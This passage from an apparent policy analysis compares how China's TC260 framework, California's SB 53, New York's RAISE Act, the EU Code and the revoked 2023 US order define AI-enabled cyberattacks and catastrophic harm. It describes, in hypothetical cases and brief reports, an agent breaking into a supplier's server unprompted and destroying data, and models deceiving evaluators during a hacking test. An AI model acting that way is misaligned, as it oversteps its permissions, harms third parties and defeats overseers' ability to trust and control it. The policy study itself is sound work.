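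Version 3.0 is much less certain to improve on the 2024 tampering measure where the user is the attacker. In it, TC260 states a general aim to prevent abuse and malicious use, and wants developers, service providers and users each to be responsible for safety. The measures that Chinese media have highlighted would still do little to stop a criminal who controls the agent. The broadcast included neither monitoring for attack behaviour nor testing how much a model helps a beginner carry out an attack.

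The Chinese text has about three pages of technical countermeasures for all application risks, including the three cyber entries, and a separate framework of about nine pages for managing the risks of agents. This suggests that the drafters put more effort into agents, though length is a crude measure and some of the advice on agents may also help against misuse. A company that follows the document will probably learn more about controlling its own agents than about dealing with hostile customers.

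Two of the organisations that helped draft version 3.0 have commented on testing. In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre says that China still lacks regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Guardrail tests could show whether a model helps hackers if they include realistic attack tasks, as CAISI's did. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that would combine companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Neither mentions testing a model's hacking ability.

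TC260 has also kept the three grading factors of version 2.0, which are no easier to apply to autonomous attacks than to misuse. The research model that carried out most of the July break-in had no public users, so a grader who counted users would have given it the lowest mark for scale.

### A yardstick for regulators

Version 3.0 is no more binding than its predecessors. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said on state television that it is not mandatory, but that regulators can use it as a "yardstick" when they supervise companies (CCTV News, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) translates Wen's word as "benchmark". Wen also said that companies that follow the framework will win more trust from users.

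Wen's comment fits the way Chinese regulators have used other voluntary texts, though Wen is an academic and was not announcing a policy. Someone still needs an occasion to apply such a text. For generative AI services, that occasion is the filing procedure, and agents may soon get something similar. Zhao Jingwu reports that a new national plan for digital development, issued by the party's cyberspace commission, calls for better assessment and filing of agents, models that run on users' devices, and human-like interactive services.

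If regulators set up such a procedure, an official reviewing an agent could ask about hostile users under 2.2.3(a) and how the provider prevents the attacks described in 2.2.3(c), even before the planned mandatory standard on agents takes effect. But a procedure for products offered to the public would probably have missed the model that did most of the damage in July, because OpenAI was running it internally and never meant to release it.

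## How the Chinese categories compare with Western definitions of catastrophic harm

None of the three cyber entries in TC260's version 3.0 specifies how much damage an attack must do to count. A California law already in force and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 both set the threshold for an AI catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in property damage. But the Chinese list covers people's use of AI to attack others, which both state laws mostly leave out.

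### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above one of the two thresholds in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

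- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- engaged, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", in a cyberattack, or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is one whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 computing operations. A model trained with less computation falls outside the act even if it is very good at hacking. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may require another law.

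Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, test for those capabilities and reduce the risk. The act lets developers choose the thresholds and doesn't forbid any release. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

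Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. A developer violates the law by failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow its own framework. A developer that followed a lenient framework and reported honestly would owe nothing under SB 53 even if its model caused a billion dollars in damage, though victims could still sue under other laws.

New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same wording in its definition. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the frameworks that the two states require identical. That is nearly right, but New York requires developers to describe theirs "in detail".

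The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is stricter on reporting and enforcement. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial services department can add reporting requirements. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, so it could apply to a Chinese company whose model passes the computing threshold. In both states, smaller developers must also report incidents, but only large developers face penalties for failing to do so.

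### How the human attacker dropped out of the California bill

In July 2025, SB 53 still covered human attackers who used AI. The bill's list of "dangerous capabilities" included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A model that helped a criminal shut down a power grid would have met that description. Limited human intervention was a condition only in a separate item, on crimes such as extortion and theft.

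By September the legislature had moved this list into the definition of catastrophic risk. It now put cyberattacks and other crimes in a single item, and the condition about human oversight applied to both. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists this change among several that narrowed the bill in response to opponents. It doesn't explain why attacks under human direction were excluded.

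The legislature may not have noticed the effect of merging the two items. In the second analysis, the committee still warns that malicious groups, including state-sponsored ones, could use frontier models to attack critical infrastructure such as power grids, and the enacted law's findings mention "malicious uses" and "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking". However, the change from "limited human intervention" to the much stricter "no meaningful human oversight" looks like a deliberate choice to keep the clause narrow. The analyses don't settle whether the legislature intended the effect of the merger.

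SB 53 counts giving a terrorist expert help to make a pathogen as a catastrophic risk, but it may not cover helping the same terrorist crash a hospital network. A defender of the narrower clause could argue that criminal law already deals with people who attack power grids, and that a developer can't control what every customer does, but both points also apply to people who build biological weapons. TC260 made a similar distinction in version 1.0, where the exclusion of sensitive training data applied to physical weapons and not to cyber weapons.

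Developers can still cover human hackers in their published frameworks, which the major companies had before the law required them, according to its findings. If a company does cover them, the attorney general might try to hold it to that promise. However, the act defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a court could treat anything beyond that as voluntary.

### Cyber offence in the European Code

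The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, comes closer to the Chinese list. According to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch AI policy organisation, the Code names four systemic risks that need particular attention: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

In the Code, cyber offence means helping with large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including ones on critical infrastructure. A model can pose this risk by making such attacks easier for malicious people, much as in TC260's entry 2.2.3(a). An agent that attacks without being told to would fit more naturally under loss of control. The Code sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage for either category.

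Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. CSET explains that companies that sign have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove their compliance in other ways. The European Commission can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

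A signatory has to consider these risks at each major decision, such as a release or a large training run, and send the Commission's AI Office a report before it puts the model on the market. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler method conclusively rules out the risk. That standard is demanding but hard to define for cyber offence. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, describes the benchmarks for systemic risks as still in development. Two providers could therefore test similar models quite differently and both claim to have met the standard.

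### The sentence TC260 shares with the 2023 order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023, a little over ten months before TC260 released version 1.0. The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" in terms that resemble entry 3.2.2(c) of version 1.0, which covers the misuse of "dual-use items and technologies".

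| Element | Executive Order 14110 | Version 1.0, entry 3.2.2(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Interests at risk | "security, national economic security, national public health or safety" | "national security, economic security, and public health security" |
| Help for beginners | "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons | "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, and use" weapons |
| Physical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Nuclear, biological and chemical, and missiles |
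| Method of cyberattack | "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | "automatic vulnerability discovering and exploiting" |
| Targets | "a wide range of potential targets of cyber attacks" | "a wide range of potential targets" |
| Subject of the text | A kind of model | Harmful uses of AI in general |

Two groups writing independently about AI and weapons in 2023 would be unlikely to choose the same four verbs in the same order, followed by the same method of attack and the same phrase about targets, even though many people shared the concern. Someone involved in the Chinese text had very probably read the order or another document that repeated its wording. American agencies built guidance on the order's definition, so the wording could have come from that guidance.

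One weakness of this comparison is that TC260 published version 1.0 in both Chinese and English, and the resemblance to the order is in the English text. A translator who knew the order could have used its phrases for a Chinese sentence that was only roughly similar. This could explain some of the vocabulary, but it explains the sequence of ideas less convincingly, since a translator would normally take that from the original.

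The similarity is much weaker evidence that TC260 borrowed American policy. The order's definition applied to models with at least tens of billions of parameters and triggered a duty to report to the government, but TC260 adopted neither the size threshold nor the reporting duty. The order also included models that could evade human control through deception, whereas TC260 put loss of control under a different heading and described it in different words. TC260 also seems to have adapted the shared sentence to fit its own list, since it dropped radiological weapons and added missiles, as it did elsewhere in the document.

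President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and TC260 probably removed cyber weapons from its dual-use entry that September, but there is no good reason to connect the two changes. Nothing in the accounts of version 2.0 suggests that the revocation prompted the removal, and version 3.0 brought cyber weapons back while the order remained revoked.

### Four points of comparison

| Text | Who acts in a cyberattack | How much harm | What duty follows | Can a regulator enforce it? |
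|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260's version 3.0 | A person in 2.2.3(a), an agent in 2.2.3(c) | No minimum | None | Not directly |
| SB 53 | A model without meaningful human oversight | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents in 15 days | Yes, with penalties up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | A similar framework; report incidents in 72 hours | Yes, with penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million |
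| EU Code | A person under cyber offence, the model under loss of control | No fixed amount | Assess and reduce the risk before release; report serious incidents | Yes, through the AI Act |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | Either | None, as the test was the model's size and ability | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Yes, while it was in force |

SB 53 uses the thresholds in the harm column in two ways. An incident report is usually required only after the harm has happened. For its own framework, a developer must assess whether its model could foreseeably contribute to harm on that scale, such as a billion-dollar attack, even if the harm never occurs.

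The 2023 order classified models by their size and abilities rather than the harm they might do. A large enough model could qualify if someone could "easily" modify it to become dangerous, even if it had safeguards. This suited open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. Until officials set other conditions, companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (the figure California later used) and on some smaller biological models. Their reports had to include the results of any tests of a model's ability to find software flaws and write exploits. The order didn't require companies to run such tests, at least until official testing guidance existed.

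TC260's framework is weakest on duties and enforcement, but a government can also control a model without a formal definition. In June 2026, the US federal government had no definition comparable to SB 53's, yet it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a Carnegie Europe paper, reports that this effectively disabled the models for all customers. The models returned on 1 July. Chinese officials have similar informal power when they review a company's filing.

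The nearest federal successor to the 2023 definition is "covered frontier model", a term in the White House's 2026 order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, and developers can voluntarily give the government access to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order expands oversight of these models without requiring a licence.

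### Three cases

The cases below are hypothetical and assume that the developer and its model are large enough for every text to apply. The third case has two versions, which differ only in the damage caused.

| Case | TC260's framework | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU Code | 2023 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing fraud with small losses | Included | Excluded | Almost certainly excluded | The fraud alone would not matter |
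| Attack on a power grid, directed by a person, costing $2 billion | Included | Excluded if the person supervises the attack | Included | The model would probably have qualified |
| Unprompted attack by an agent, trivial damage | Included since version 3.0 | Below the threshold, and rarely reportable | A warning sign, but perhaps not reportable | Would depend on what the model could do |
| Unprompted attack by an agent, more than $1 billion in damage | Included, with no added duty | Included | Included | The model would probably have qualified |

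**The phishing fraud.** A criminal uses a chatbot to write convincing emails and steals $30,000 from the staff of one company. Version 1.0 lists phishing as a way to abuse AI. The fraud fits version 3.0 slightly less well because entry 2.2.3(a) emphasises complex attacks.

SB 53 excludes the fraud both because a person is in charge and because the loss is far too small. It would still exclude the fraud if the criminal repeated it at 40,000 companies and stole $1.2 billion, because a person would still be in charge and the threshold applies to a "single incident". The July 2025 draft also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", which could have covered the total loss.

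Ordinary criminal law applies in any case. The June 2026 order directs the US justice department to prioritise AI-assisted cybercrime under existing laws, including those on hacking and wire fraud. In China, a provider of a public AI service that discovers the fraud must act against the user.

In one hypothetical case, an attacker uses a frontier model to break into a power grid operator's network and destroy $2 billion of equipment. The attacker chooses the target, reads the model's reports and approves each step. This is clearly misuse under the Chinese list, and under version 1.0 the program might even have counted as a cyber weapon.

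The attack isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because it has meaningful human supervision. The clause on evading control doesn't apply either, since the model is doing what its user wants. The developer would have to report the attack only if it met another part of the incident definition. For example, if the attacker had stolen the model's weights and the blackout killed somebody, the theft would be reportable.

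The answer could change if the attacker typed one instruction and left the agent to run overnight. Whether the clause applies depends on how closely people supervise the conduct, regardless of who wanted it. A court could decide that the agent had no meaningful oversight, or that choosing the target was meaningful intervention. Under TC260's framework, the case stays in 2.2.3(a) either way, because a person decided to attack.

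TC260 separates its entries by whether a person or the AI initiated the attack, while California looks at how much human supervision there was, so the two tests can disagree. Suppose an agent attacks another company while an engineer is watching it closely, and the engineer reacts too late to stop it. TC260 would classify this as an autonomous attack. The developer could argue that California's cyberattack clause doesn't cover it because the engineer was supervising, although the clause on evading control might still apply.

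SB 53 counts damage to property or loss of it, but expressly excludes falls in share prices. In a blackout, much of the $2 billion might be lost wages and sales, and it is doubtful that these would count. In Europe, providers have two days to report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, according to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. A provider could argue that a blackout wasn't irreversible if the power came back after three days.

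The repair agent from earlier examples breaks into a supplier's server, unprompted, to fetch a missing file, and the supplier spends $5,000 on cleaning up. Version 1.0 had no entry for such an attack, but section 2.2.3(c) of TC260's latest version describes it almost exactly.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have required the developer to report the break-in, since it covered any loss of control that caused property damage or financial loss. Under the enacted version, loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside tests designed to provoke it.

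The break-in at Hugging Face is a possible example, because a UN panel found that OpenAI's models had deceived evaluators. The exception probably wouldn't apply, since the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. SB 53 therefore arguably required a report even without large losses, if the models were above the computing threshold. In Europe, a provider has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but a $5,000 break-in might not qualify.

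If the agent also deletes the supplier's databases, permanently destroying $1.5 billion worth of data, SB 53 clearly applies and the developer has 15 days to report. Under the New York law, it would have 72 hours. Almost nothing changes under the Chinese framework, because the same entry covers the case. That entry mentions large, sudden incidents as the serious outcome, but no duty depends on whether one occurs. China's binding incident-reporting rules would require the supplier to notify the authorities within hours if its systems were in China.

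### Can a list be compared with a statute?

The comparison is arguably unfair because California's definition is part of a law, which needs thresholds so that companies know when they have to act. TC260's framework lists risks and imposes no obligations on companies, so it did not need to specify how much damage an attack must cause to count as catastrophic.

TC260 doesn't treat a phishing email as a catastrophe just because the email is on its list, which is a good reason to doubt any claim that China has a "broader definition of catastrophe" than California. For the same reason, the cases can't show which government takes cyberattacks more seriously, and counting the Chinese column's four inclusions as a better score would be misleading.

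The objection is weaker when the comparison is about who acts. One text covers human attackers and the other mostly doesn't, and that difference is clear without a damage threshold. Thresholds also don't consistently separate Chinese definitions from Western ones, since the EU Code and the 2023 order don't set fixed amounts of damage either.

China's incident-reporting rules also set numerical thresholds. The threshold for the top level of the CAC's draft scale is 100 million yuan (about $15 million) in direct losses, less than a sixtieth of California's figure. But the Chinese threshold applies to the organisation whose network suffered the incident, while California's applies to the developer of the model.

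### Governments' own hacking

All of these texts say little about governments' own use of AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The 2023 order exempted AI in national security systems from its testing guidelines, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The cyber entries in TC260's framework contain no such exemption, since the framework is only advisory and has nothing to exempt the state from, but they don't mention Chinese state hacking either.

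This matters because governments are among the most capable attackers. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe how China-linked groups used Anthropic's Claude against foreign governments and critical infrastructure in 2025, in what they call the first publicly reported large-scale operation of its kind. SB 53 exempts only the American federal government, so its exemption wouldn't cover that operation. But the law also requires that an attack have no meaningful human oversight, which could well exclude the operation if its operators were still making the important decisions. California's law is therefore weak even against the foreign state hackers its legislators worried about.

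Most of these texts are about companies' duties, and the omission doesn't undermine a comparison of those duties. But it means that none of the texts is a good measure of the total danger from AI cyberattacks. It also creates a conflict of interest in the newest American scheme. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency that breaks into foreign networks, decides which models deserve early government scrutiny. The officials who judge how dangerous a model's hacking skills are may therefore also want to use them.
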